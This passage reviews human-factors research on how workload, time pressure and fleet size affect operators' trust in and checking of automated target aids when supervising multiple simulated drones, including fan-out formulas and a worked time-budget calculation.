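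In this explanation, changes in attention cause changes in trust. It differs from Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which operators who look less see fewer failures and go on trusting the aid. Karpinsky and colleagues found no difference in trust between aids that missed faults and aids that gave false alarms, so the type of error does not seem to reconcile the two accounts, even though a missed fault is easy to overlook and a false alarm lights a warning.

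Sato and colleagues wondered whether people had neglected the aid because nothing was at stake. They asked 40 people to do the same two tasks in two 20-minute blocks, one with easier tracking and one with harder. They warned half the participants that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, but never carried out the threat. With harder tracking, average trust in the aid's performance fell among people who had received no warning and rose among those who had.

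The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the paper's title implies. Sato and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without it. A value above 3 conventionally counts as substantial evidence for the effect. The Bayes factor for the difference in pattern between the groups was 4.6, but the values for the change within each group were only 0.75 and 1.88, so neither change was convincing alone. Harder tracking also barely changed workload ratings, which averaged 51.7, compared with 49.8 for easier tracking, on a scale from 6 to 126. People looked at the gauges for about as long in both conditions, though more of their eye movements went from the gauges back to the tracking task when tracking was harder. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when operators feel busier.

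A later experiment raised workload more successfully. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, added a fuel management task with no aid and analysed data from 34 people. Harder tracking raised the average workload rating from 66 to 77. The share of time participants spent looking at the gauges fell from 13% to 11%, and they took about half a second longer to respond to the aid's warnings. When the warning was correct, they made more errors in dealing with the fault (9% compared with 6%).

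In this experiment, Sato and colleagues also varied how important the tracking was. They based each participant's tracking target on that person's performance in practice. One group had to track more accurately than in practice, while the other could track less accurately. The table shows average trust in the aid's performance in both experiments by Sato and colleagues, on a scale from 5 to 60.

| Group | Easier tracking | Harder tracking |
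|---|---|---|
| No warning about poor performance (2019) | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Warned about repeating the experiment (2019) | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| Allowed to let tracking get worse (2022) | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| Told to put tracking first (2022) | 42.8 | 42.8 |

When load rose, trust fell clearly only in the group that could let its tracking get worse. Sato and colleagues had expected trust to fall in the other group, which had to concentrate on tracking. That group looked at the gauges less but showed no clear drop in trust, which fits poorly with the idea that people trust an aid less because they see less of it.

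Another possible explanation is the questionnaire's wording. One item is "The automated aid's advice reliably helps me perform well." Someone struggling with the joystick could agree with this less strongly without thinking the aid had become less accurate. The same participants also completed a second trust questionnaire, with items such as "The system is dependable", and its scores gave no substantial evidence that load affected trust.

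### Interruptions spread attention out

Tracking requires almost continuous attention, but much of a drone operator's extra work arrives as separate events, such as messages. *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024) reports an experiment that varied both kinds of demand. Forty students tracked a target and monitored gauges with a 70% reliable aid while 4 or 16 radio messages interrupted them in each 20-minute session. The number of interruptions affected response time but not trust.

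Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed the eye movements from this experiment. Dwell time doesn't show how predictably people move their eyes between displays. Cui and colleagues therefore used two measures of entropy, or unpredictability:

stationary entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

transition entropy = −Σ pᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a person is looking at display *i*, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that their gaze moves from display *i* to display *j*. Stationary entropy is high when people spread their gaze evenly. With three displays, it is about 1.58 for someone who looks at each a third of the time, and about 0.57 for someone who spends 90% of the time on one and 5% on each of the others. Transition entropy is high when it is hard to predict where a person will look next.

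When tracking was harder, people concentrated their gaze on fewer places (average stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58) and moved between them more predictably (transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19). More frequent messages increased both measures. Cui and colleagues think that people who expected interruptions scanned all the displays more widely. They doubt that responding to the messages caused the change, because there were only 12 extra messages of 30 seconds each. But those messages add up to six minutes of a 20-minute session, so responding to them could account for at least part of the change.

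The contrast matters for drone work because adding a vehicle could create either kind of demand. An aircraft that needs steering would keep the operator looking at one place, while one that flies itself and occasionally sends a message would make them look around the screen. Operators who scan more widely don't necessarily check better, though, because they can look at each display too briefly to judge it.

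Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, compared these entropy measures with trust ratings, also using data from Sato and colleagues. People whose eye movements were less predictable reported more trust in the aid's performance, whereas one might expect them to report less if trust made people neglect an aid. People who scan widely may see more of what the aid does and come to trust it, or something else may affect both scanning and trust.

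### Less looking without more trust

The 2022 experiment provides the clearest evidence that people can look at the gauges less without trusting the aid more. Participants told to put the separate tracking task first spent 10% of the time looking at the gauges, compared with 14% in the other group. They took 3.75 seconds to respond to correct warnings, compared with 2.42 seconds, and made errors on 11% of them, compared with 3%. Yet average trust in the aid's performance did not detectably differ between the two groups, at 42.8 and 43.0.

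The fuel task suggests the same conclusion. It had no aid for people to trust, but the share of time they spent looking at it fell from 45% to 36% when tracking got harder. This was a drop of one fifth, slightly more than the proportional drop for the gauges. Demanding manual work seems to have drawn attention away from the other tasks whether or not they were automated.

These results concern attention more than undetected aid failures, because in both experiments by Sato and colleagues the aid's only errors were false alarms, and a red light signalled every real fault. Participants handled false alarms about as accurately when tracking was harder, so the small loss of looking time did not make them accept more of the aid's errors. An aid that also missed faults would have tested whether they noticed problems without a warning. The 2019 experiment with 96 people did include missed faults,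 and higher workload made people worse at detecting the automation's failures.

Higher load can therefore reduce checking without raising trust. There is good evidence that manual tasks draw attention away from automated ones, and the controllers' eye movements link looking less with missing a failure, although the overlay experiment shows that looking is not always enough. There is less direct evidence that uneventful experience encourages people to look less, and the evidence that trust causes poor monitoring is mostly correlational and inconsistent. People may still need some trust in an aid before they leave a task largely to it, and trust may have more influence when they have time to spare. But operators who report low trust during a busy period may still not be checking the aid's output.

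## How much checking does the time allow as vehicles are added?

An operator who distrusts an aid can still check only as many of its outputs as time permits. Researchers who study robot teams estimate how far one person's attention will stretch with a measure called fan-out, the number of similar, independent vehicles that one operator can service. It depends on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to restore it. The operator can service other vehicles during each one's neglect time, so

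fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If a drone can fly for 90 seconds without help and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can service nine others during those 90 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.

### Vehicles that have to wait

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that drones often have to wait. One may queue while the operator deals with another, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. It also waits while the operator works out a solution, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as interaction time. If WT is the waiting that comes from queues and unnoticed problems,

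fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

In the example above, 20 seconds of waiting would reduce fan-out from 10 to 4.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. They rerouted drones when plans changed and answered questions from a superior officer. With three versions of the software, they also armed and fired the weapons themselves. The fourth version armed and fired automatically unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone completed one half-hour session with seven changes of plan and another with 13.

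Vehicles waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits to the formula, the predicted capacity for the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was for management by exception, which should leave the operator with little to do. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on capacity, not a forecast.

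The program recorded a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. An operator studying the map before clicking would have been recorded the same way, so some of this time may have been spent thinking. But if the program's classification is broadly right, most of the delay arose while operators were free to act. People using one version became absorbed in its suggestions for avoiding busy periods later in the mission and neglected drones that needed them now. So operators won't necessarily check something even when they have time.

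Fan-out also depends on the conditions in which researchers measure it. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared several fan-out formulas with the performance of 12 people who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze. The teams did best with four to six robots. The simple formula gave a higher fan-out when the researchers measured the times with more robots. With only two robots, people kept adjusting the routes, and each adjustment cut a neglect period short. Including waiting times made the predictions more consistent, but they were too low.

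A vehicle can stay within its limits while its target aid makes mistakes. In *FleetScape*, a study of building inspection, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that six professional pilots could manage 5 to 10 simulated drones, but with larger fleets they shifted to reacting to problems as they came up. That may be a sensible way to handle low batteries, which set off a warning. It won't reveal that the aid has labelled a friendly tank as an enemy, because a wrong label sets off no warning. Fan-out therefore has to be supplemented with an estimate of how many of the aid's outputs the operator has time to examine.

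### A time budget for checking

The following is a calculation with made-up values, not an experimental finding. Suppose that an operator has *N* vehicles, each of which sends *k* target-aid outputs a minute, and that checking one output takes *c* seconds. Other duties take up a fraction *b* of the operator's time regardless of fleet size, plus a fraction *d* for each vehicle. The operator then has 60(1 − *b* − *dN*) seconds a minute for checking, and checking everything would take *Nkc* seconds. The share of outputs that the operator can check is

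*s* = the smaller of 1 and 60(1 − *b* − *dN*) / (*Nkc*).

Suppose each vehicle sends one output a minute (*k* = 1) and each check takes 10 seconds (*c* = 10). Fixed duties take 20% of the operator's time (*b* = 0.2), and each vehicle takes another 5% (*d* = 0.05). The aid is right 90% of the time (*r* = 0.9), a check catches 90% of the aid's errors (*q* = 0.9), and the operator accepts every unchecked output. The operator then lets through *Nk*(1 − *r*)(1 − *sq*) errors a minute.

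| Vehicles | Seconds a minute available for checks | Seconds needed to check everything | Share of outputs checked | Errors let through per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 20 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 36 | 40 | 90% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 24 | 80 | 30% | 0.58 |

Going from four vehicles to eight doubles the number of errors the aid makes, but the number that get through rises almost eightfold, from about one every 13 minutes to more than one every two minutes. The extra vehicles produce more outputs to check and leave the operator less time to check them, so the operator completes only 2.4 checks a minute with eight vehicles, compared with 3.6 with four.

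More work can also reduce checking without more vehicles. If an operator kept four vehicles but fixed duties grew from 20% to about 47% of the time, the share of outputs checked would fall to 50%, the same as with six vehicles in the table. The operator would let through fewer errors than with six vehicles (0.22 a minute compared with 0.33), because four aids produce fewer outputs. If the vehicles needed no attention apart from their target images (*d* = 0), an operator with eight could check 60% of the outputs instead of 30%.

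Some of the calculation's assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that outputs arrive evenly, but real ones may come in bursts, so that some expire while waiting and at other times the operator has nothing to check. It also assumes that the operator works every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If the operator in the example were busy only 70% of the time, the share checked would be 45% with four vehicles, 20% with six and about 8% with eight.

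In other ways, the example may be too pessimistic. Its operator picks outputs to check at random, but a real one could pick those that look doubtful. This may get harder as the fleet grows, since Crandall and Cummings estimated that people with more robots were worse at choosing which one to help next. Operators might also speed up. But in the maze experiment, interactions were only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, even though part of the work was a visual search like the one a target image requires.

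*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) provides more realistic values for the length and accuracy of a check. Forty military aircrew flew a low-altitude route in virtual reality while simulated drones sent them ten target proposals in 15 minutes. Each proposal included a statement of the target's position relative to a reference point, and the aircrew had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct. Half of the statements were wrong.

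On their first flight, the aircrew took almost eight seconds per judgement and got about half wrong, which is no better than guessing. Some then practised the judgement for 45 minutes on a computer. The next day, those who had practised took 6.0 seconds and got 25% wrong, while those who hadn't took 7.1 seconds and got 43% wrong. These error rates include correct statements that people rejected, so they don't show exactly how many wrong statements a check would catch. If people accepted wrong statements as often as they rejected correct ones, a check would have caught about 50% of wrong statements at first and 75% after practice.

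With eight vehicles and the other values unchanged, an eight-second check that catches half the errors would let through 0.65 errors a minute. A six-second check that catches three-quarters would let through 0.50. In this calculation, practice helps, but less than having four fewer vehicles. Judging a spatial statement while flying a jet also differs from identifying a tank on a screen, so an actual target aid would need its own measurements.

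Many experiments leave much more time than the example. In the tank simulation by Wohleber and colleagues, the four drones together sent a little more than one image a minute to the two queues. At ten seconds each, checking them all would have taken the students about 11 seconds a minute. Other tasks came slowly too, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason for any wrong answers the students accepted.

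### When is it reasonable not to check?

With eight vehicles, the operator in the example leaves 70% of outputs unchecked but is never idle, so it would be unfair to call this complacency. Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that operators are complacent only if they check an automated display less often than the best possible strategy requires. Even operators who follow that strategy will miss some failures, because they can't watch every display at once.

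For a single output, the best strategy comes from comparing the costs of checking and not checking. Let *L* be the cost of acting on a wrong output and *w* the value of a second spent on something else. Accepting the output unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*L*, where *r* is the chance that the output is right. Checking takes *c* seconds, worth *cw*, and still lets through the errors that the check fails to catch, which adds (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*L*. Checking is cheaper when

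(1 − *r*)*L* > *cw* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*L*,

which simplifies to

(1 − *r*)*qL* > *cw*.

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents and the right side is what the check costs. Rearranging gives the reliability above which it is better to accept the output:

*r*\* = 1 − *cw* / (*qL*).

Task load changes *w*, the value of a second of the operator's time. When the operator has little else to do, *w* is close to zero and nearly every output is worth checking. When messages and route changes pile up, *w* rises, which lowers *r*\*, the reliability above which the operator should accept outputs unchecked. Suppose that a check takes 10 seconds and catches 90% of errors, and that an error does as much harm as losing 200 seconds of work in a quiet period. In the quiet period, the operator should accept outputs unchecked only if the aid is more than 94.4% reliable. If a busier period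 makes each second twice as valuable, this threshold falls to 88.9%. An operator whose aid is 90% reliable should therefore check its outputs in the quiet period and accept them unchecked in the busy one, although neither the aid nor the operator's trust in it has changed.

The harm an error could do matters just as much. If a wrong output could lead to a strike on friendly troops, an operator might value avoiding it 100 times as highly. The threshold in the busy period would then be about 99.9%, and skipping a check to handle ordinary messages would almost never be justified. If the operator still ran out of time, the choice would mainly be between one check and another. It would be best to start with the outputs for which (1 − *r*)*qL*/*c* is highest, those that are doubtful, dangerous if wrong and quick to check. An operator who did this and still accepted most outputs unchecked would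 be relying on the aid without being complacent. Giving that operator fewer vehicles would help more than urging them to be more careful.

An operator would find this rule hard to apply during a mission. There is no agreed figure for *L* when lives are at stake, and operators who check few outputs may misjudge *r*. Someone who believes that a 95% reliable aid is 99% reliable will think a check is worth a fifth of its true value. Deciding to stop checking would follow logically from this belief but would still be a mistake. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore makes it harder to demonstrate complacency but doesn't show that operators who check little have found the best strategy.

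There is one more cost to include. A person who checks an output may reject it when it was right. If *f* is the chance of this happening and *M* is its cost, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*)*qL* − *rfM* > *cw*.

In most laboratory tasks, every wrong answer counts the same, so *L* and *M* are equal. If an aid is 95% reliable and a person's checks catch 90% of its errors, wrongly rejecting more than about 5% of its correct outputs will make the final answers less accurate than the aid's own, even if checking takes no time. Hurrying the person could then improve the results by discouraging them from overruling the aid.

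### What people do when they have less time

Rice and several collaborators looked for this effect in a series of experiments, including *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment in which Rice and Keller (2009) gave people a highly reliable aid and either enough time or too little. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and performed worse than the aid would have alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better.

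Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the target was to find, and time pressure helped less when targets were easy. This fits the calculation, because people who can find a target easily should catch more of the aid's errors and reject fewer of its correct answers, so stopping them from checking should help less.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports the closest test to a drone operator's work. People searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an aid of either high or low reliability, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when reliability was low. The second result doesn't by itself show that people were wrong to depend on the poorer aid, since hurrying also makes their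 own searching worse. But it does mean a busier operator who accepts more outputs can do better with one aid and worse with another.

Operators can also keep relying on an aid after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions of target detection with a 95% reliable aid, under time pressure in one session, both or neither. Students who had to hurry in the first session continued to follow the aid in the second, even when they had time to overrule it, and performed just as well. Following such a reliable aid worked in their favour. An operator who learned the same habit during a busy hour might keep it after the aid moved to unfamiliar terrain and became less accurate, but the experiment didn't test this.

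Other researchers have had difficulty reproducing the benefit. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two luggage-screening experiments. Participants searched X-ray images by hand or with an aid of high or low reliability, and one of the time limits was 4.5 seconds. Time pressure didn't improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

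In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) then measured how much of each image people examined. They showed participants an entire X-ray for a fifth of a second before covering it. To see it again, participants had to move a small window over it with the mouse. They had either five or ten seconds to decide whether the bag contained a gun or a knife. In half of the trials, an aid that was 85% reliable gave its answer first. In every 60 images, it raised eight false alarms and missed one target.

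Among the 45 people in the analysis, those with five seconds detected targets less accurately than those with more time, and uncovered less of the image when there was no target. This is direct evidence that people check less when they have less time, although a shorter limit would have this effect with or without an aid. The aid made performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability.

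The researchers had excluded three other people, all from the group with five seconds, who in the second half of the experiment either never responded or never uncovered any of the image before answering. That was reasonable for a study of visual search, but in a study of reliance, anyone who answered without uncovering the image would have been of particular interest. The three made up one in eight of the people assigned to that group, though they may have given up on the task.

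Rieger and Manzey used the same mouse technique in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, this time with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people worse at telling targets from non-targets when they worked without the aid, but made no difference when they had it. They searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid, so they seem to have followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Even so, they never did as well as the aid alone, which shows that people can check too little to catch an aid's errors and still overrule it often enough to make their own decisions less accurate than its advice.

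In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) separated people's own judgements from their responses to an automated aid. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw a simulated facial recognition system's decision and could change their answer. They knew the system was 92.3% accurate.

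The system's advice improved accuracy at all three durations, and improved it most when people had seen the faces only briefly. This is consistent with the break-even rule, under which people should give more weight to an aid when their own judgement is less reliable. But average accuracy remained below the system's 92.3%. When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every duration.

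Each person saw only two of the system's errors at each duration, so the experiment gives a much better estimate of how often people benefited from correct advice than of how well they resisted wrong advice. The faces had also disappeared by the time the advice arrived, so participants could only reconsider what they remembered, whereas a drone operator can often look at the image again. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The easier faces may have left the aid with little to add, like the easy targets in Tunstall and Rice's experiment.

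People also make worse decisions about vehicles when they have less time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they reported higher workload and were less accurate in deciding when to use the advice. Greater transparency improved their decisions but didn't remove the effect of the shorter time. An explanation can help an operator but also make a check longer, because it takes time to read.

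Together, the experiments support the prediction that people check less and follow an aid more when time is short. They give weaker support to the idea that people do this only when it is worthwhile. Rice and Keller's participants tended to ignore a highly reliable aid when they had time, although following it would have given better results. The drone experiment is inconclusive because performance with the less reliable aid could have suffered from poorer searching, greater dependence on the aid, or both. The benefit of hurrying people also seems to depend on the task, since it appeared in Rice's target searches but not in the luggage experiments.

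None of these experiments changed the number of vehicles. Most also gave people only one task, so a shorter limit left less time for checking but didn't raise the value of spending that time elsewhere. The 2022 experiment by Sato and colleagues came closer to changing *w*, because it required some people to track more accurately while an aid monitored the gauges. These people looked at the gauges less and responded to warnings more slowly, but didn't report less trust in the aid. The aid's errors were all false alarms, so the experiment couldn't show whether prioritizing tracking made people miss more faults that the aid failed to report.

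## What happened when experimenters added vehicles?

An operator who takes on another drone has more target images to judge, usually another video window to watch, and another set of routes, fuel levels and faults to manage. The operator also has to switch between vehicles more often. Most experimenters have changed all of these together and measured how well people did the whole job. Very few have measured how often people accepted an aid's mistakes as the number of drones grew.

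### From one drone to two, and from three to five

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (2003; journal version 2005), Wickens, Dixon and Chang had 24 pilots fly simulated reconnaissance missions with one drone and with two. Each drone had its own complete workstation, so the second one doubled every part of the job. For each drone, pilots flew to ten locations and reported what was there, watched the camera picture for other targets along the way, and monitored gauges for faults. When they reached a location or saw a target, they had to circle, zoom in and inspect it. Pilots had no software to help them find targets.

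Pilots did worse on all three tasks with two drones than with one, though how much worse varied. In one condition, pilots heard flight instructions and fault warnings instead of seeing them on the screen. In another, an autopilot kept the drones on their flight paths. Both kinds of help improved performance and reduced the drop caused by adding a second drone.

Wickens and colleagues also examined how well pilots could do two tasks at once. Suppose that inspecting a target with one drone takes 20 seconds and dealing with a fault on the other takes 10. A pilot who can work on only one task at a time needs 30 seconds for both, but one who can share attention between them may need less, particularly if one task uses the eyes and the other the ears. Some of the data fitted the one-at-a-time account and some fitted the shared-attention account, and audible fault warnings let pilots do a good deal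 in parallel. Pilots are less likely to manage this with two target images, because nobody can look closely at two widely separated pictures at the same time, so the times for those checks should add up.

In 2003, Draper and colleagues compared two drones with four and found no significant difference, except when the number of drones combined with other variables. *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) describes that result and reports an experiment that used the same simulator to compare three drones with five. Twenty-four US Air Force Academy cadets practised until they could do every task perfectly, then completed one eight-minute trial with three drones and one with five.

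The cadets had five jobs, in order of priority. The first was to identify unknown aircraft by clicking on a red icon and typing a code word. They also accepted or rejected new routes that the computer suggested, and picked out enemy tanks in the drones' photographs without help from the computer. When an indicator light turned yellow, they had ten seconds to click on it and copy a number. Finally, they counted symbols on the map to recall later.

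| Measure | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Indicator lights dealt with correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Time to accept or reject a suggested route | 6.1 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Workload rating (higher means more workload) | 4.2 | 7.0 |

Every difference except the one for tanks was statistically significant. The cadets seem to have put the photographs first and let their performance on the indicator light suffer. Their instructions ranked the photographs above the light, and they had no aid that might have led them to look less closely. In the 1993 gauge experiment, by contrast, people had instructions to concentrate on their manual tasks, and they neglected the automated one.

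The suggested routes are more relevant to acceptance. Cadets were supposed to accept each one unless it passed through a threat area or crossed another drone's route, so every bad suggestion had a clear right answer. But Nelson and colleagues reported only how long the cadets took to respond, not how many bad routes they accepted. Cadets responded more slowly with five drones, which could mean that they checked the routes more carefully or were just busy with other tasks.

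Draper's result and Nelson's are compatible if four drones left people with enough time. In the time budget above, the imaginary operator could check 90% of outputs with four vehicles but only half with six. Performance can hold steady as a fleet grows and then fall quickly once the operator has no spare time, so finding no difference between two small fleets is weak evidence about a larger one. The number of vehicles an operator can handle before running out of time also depends on the tasks. Nelson and colleagues suspected that if a drone caught fire or a missile hit it, one person might be able to supervise only two or three.

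### Aids that were sometimes wrong

In an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), 12 people supervised one, two or four drones. They worked manually or used a decision aid under management by consent or management by exception. The aid's recommendations were correct either 100% or 95% of the time. According to Chen and colleagues, people destroyed the most targets per missile and kept their drones safest under management by consent. In *Automation and Multiple UA Control*, van Dijk and de Reus also report that consent worked better than exception with up to four aircraft.

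Participants also understood the situation best under consent and worst under exception. Their understanding declined in all three conditions as the number of drones grew, but it declined less with automation than when they worked manually.

With the 95% reliable aid, people reported more workload under consent than under exception, which Chen and colleagues attribute to double-checking the recommendations. So people seem to have kept checking, at least some of the time, because the aid was imperfect. But the ratings don't show whether they checked a smaller share of recommendations with four drones than with one. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many wrong recommendations people accepted.

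When the aid was always right, people working under consent gave it higher trust ratings as the number of drones increased. When it was right 95% of the time, trust ratings fell each time drones were added, under both consent and exception.

One possible reason is that a larger fleet produces more mistakes even though the error rate stays the same. Suppose each drone brings ten recommendations in a session. With a 95% reliable aid, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with one drone, 64% with two and 87% with four. An operator who remembers that the aid made a mistake, but not how many recommendations it gave, will trust it less in the larger fleet. This is a conjecture, and lower trust wouldn't necessarily lead to more checking.

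In a second experiment, with two or four drones, Ruff and colleagues (2004) had the computer propose new routes and identify targets. People made little use of the automation in any condition, though they used it somewhat more under greater time pressure. Management by consent no longer produced significantly better performance than management by exception. Workload rose with time pressure under exception but stayed about the same under consent.

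Operators don't automatically hand over their work to the aid when they have more vehicles or less time. But an experiment in which hardly anyone uses the aid provides little evidence about how people treat its mistakes. An aid can also make operators busier if they feel they have to stop it from doing something wrong before a timer runs out.

Levinthal and Wickens published the experiment best suited to this question in 2005 and 2006. People looked for targets with two or four drones, using an aid that was either 90% or 60% reliable. In one version of the 60% aid, misses were three times as likely as false alarms, and in the other the ratio was reversed. The researchers examined both compliance with the aid's alerts and reliance on its silence, so the experiment could show whether either one grows when people have four drones instead of two.

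Chen and colleagues describe how the kind of error affected people's behaviour, but do not say whether people behaved differently with four drones than with two. On their account, the experiment shows that people respond differently to aids that make different errors, but not whether they check less when they have more drones.

### One, two or four videos

A less well-known Air Force experiment partly answers this question. In *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009) had 18 people search one, two or four simulated drone videos for sport-utility vehicles with open tailgates. Each five-minute video showed 250 parked vehicles, ten of them targets. The drones followed their routes automatically, so each added drone meant another video to search but no routine work operating the drone.

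Six people had no aid. Another six had an aid that put the corners of a magenta square around nine of the ten targets in each video and around two ordinary vehicles. The last six had an aid that marked six targets and five ordinary vehicles. Both aids were very reliable by the definition used for the cockpit aids above, since they correctly marked or left unmarked 98.8% and 96.4% of the vehicles. They differed more in how many of their marks were right, which was nine of every 11 for the better aid and six of every 11 for the poorer one.

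Across all three groups, people found 97.5% of the targets with one video, 96.0% with two and 90.8% with four. Their average workload rating rose from 11 to 23 to 56. Operators with four videos missed more targets than those with one (about 3.7 of 40, compared with 0.25 of 10), but they also found more, about 36 instead of fewer than 10. A larger fleet can therefore be useful even when its operator becomes less accurate.

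The aid made no detectable difference to how many targets people found or to the workload they reported. False alarms were very rare and didn't increase with the number of videos. When people had four videos, the poorer aid marked 20 ordinary vehicles, so false alarms would have been common if they had accepted its marks without looking. They evidently looked at the marked vehicles and rejected those that weren't targets.

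Carretta and colleagues didn't report how often people found the targets that the aid missed, but their figures set a lower limit. Let *h* be the share of all targets that people found and *a* the share that the aid marked. In the worst case, every target that people overlooked was also one that the aid had missed. They must then have found at least

1 − (1 − *h*) / (1 − *a*)

of the aid's misses.

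| Videos | Targets found with the poorer aid | Lowest possible share of its misses caught | Targets found with the better aid | Lowest possible share of its misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 94% | 97.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 92% | 94.6% | 46% |
| 4 | 89.6% | 74% | 91.3% | 13% |

With four videos, people using the poorer aid still caught at least 74% of the targets it missed, so they can't have relied heavily on it to flag every target. For the better aid, the share could be anywhere from 13% to 100%, which is too wide a range to be useful. That aid missed only one target in ten, so even if operators overlooked only a few targets, those could include most of the ones the aid missed. The group without an aid found 91.5% of all targets with four videos, and people who ignored the aid would probably have caught about that share of its misses. The lower limit falls from 75% to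 13% in the table because the data can rule out less, not because people checked less well.

These results count against the idea that adding video feeds is enough to make people accept whatever the aid marks. But the task was easy. People without an aid found 95% of the targets overall, and a glance was enough to see whether a tailgate was open. Participants also had no other duties. Carretta and colleagues add that the visual cues saved little effort, because people had to scan all the screens to see them anyway. They suggest using sounds or vibrations to direct attention instead. With harder targets and other duties, people would have had more reason to trust the marks and less time to question them.

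### Which part of an added drone causes the trouble?

In another experiment by Carretta and colleagues, 24 people searched one-minute clips of real drone footage without an aid. They found about 75% of the targets whether they watched one, two or four videos. Average false alarms rose from 1.4 with one video to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four, but people also had more footage to search, and the averages per video were 1.4, 1.1 and 1.2. More drones can therefore produce more wrong decisions even if people judge each image as carefully as before.

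Galster and colleagues (2006) compared four, six and eight drones and varied the number of targets. According to Chen and colleagues, people generally chose the right targets, and adding drones made them only slightly worse at it. The number of targets affected their workload more than the number of drones did. But they did significantly worse at a secondary monitoring task with eight drones than with four or six. Images alone may also overwhelm an operator. In a computer model by Miller (2004), someone who did nothing but authorise weapon releases would have too much to do with 13 drones at the target densities Miller expected.

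Extra displays can themselves make people perform worse. Murray and Caldwell (1996) found that people responded more slowly when they had more displays to monitor, even when each was fairly simple. In an experiment by Martin-Emerson and Wickens (1992), people tracked a target and responded to events on another display. They did worse at both tasks once the displays were more than 6.4 degrees apart, which is about 7 centimetres at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres. Two drone videos side by side on a monitor can easily be further apart than that.

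Making the videos smaller to keep them together may lead to more false alarms. Carretta and colleagues had 16 people search one or four videos in windows that were either about 17 by 13 centimetres or half as wide and half as tall. With four videos, people made an average of 3.3 false alarms with the small windows and 1.9 with the large ones, but found 68% of targets with both. Window size made no difference with a single video. When adding a drone means shrinking the existing windows, some of the extra mistakes may come from the smaller windows rather than the operator's divided attention.

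Operators with more drones also switch tasks more often, and people tend to respond more slowly and make more errors just after a switch. In a simulated game with teams of robots, Squire and colleagues (2006) found that switching added several seconds to response times, especially when automation was involved. If a target image expires after 20 seconds, an operator who is a few seconds late may have time to click but not to check the image first.

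Some operators use a second vehicle to make the work easier. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat et al., 2016), experienced operators followed a target with two video feeds. Without being told to, many set one camera to a wide view and used the other to recognise and track the target. They coped well with two feeds but had difficulty processing three. They also had to cover a wider area with three feeds, which may have contributed to the difficulty. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) cites this work as evidence that three or more vehicles are hard to manage in target tracking, but its own experiment always used four drones and varied only their level of autonomy.

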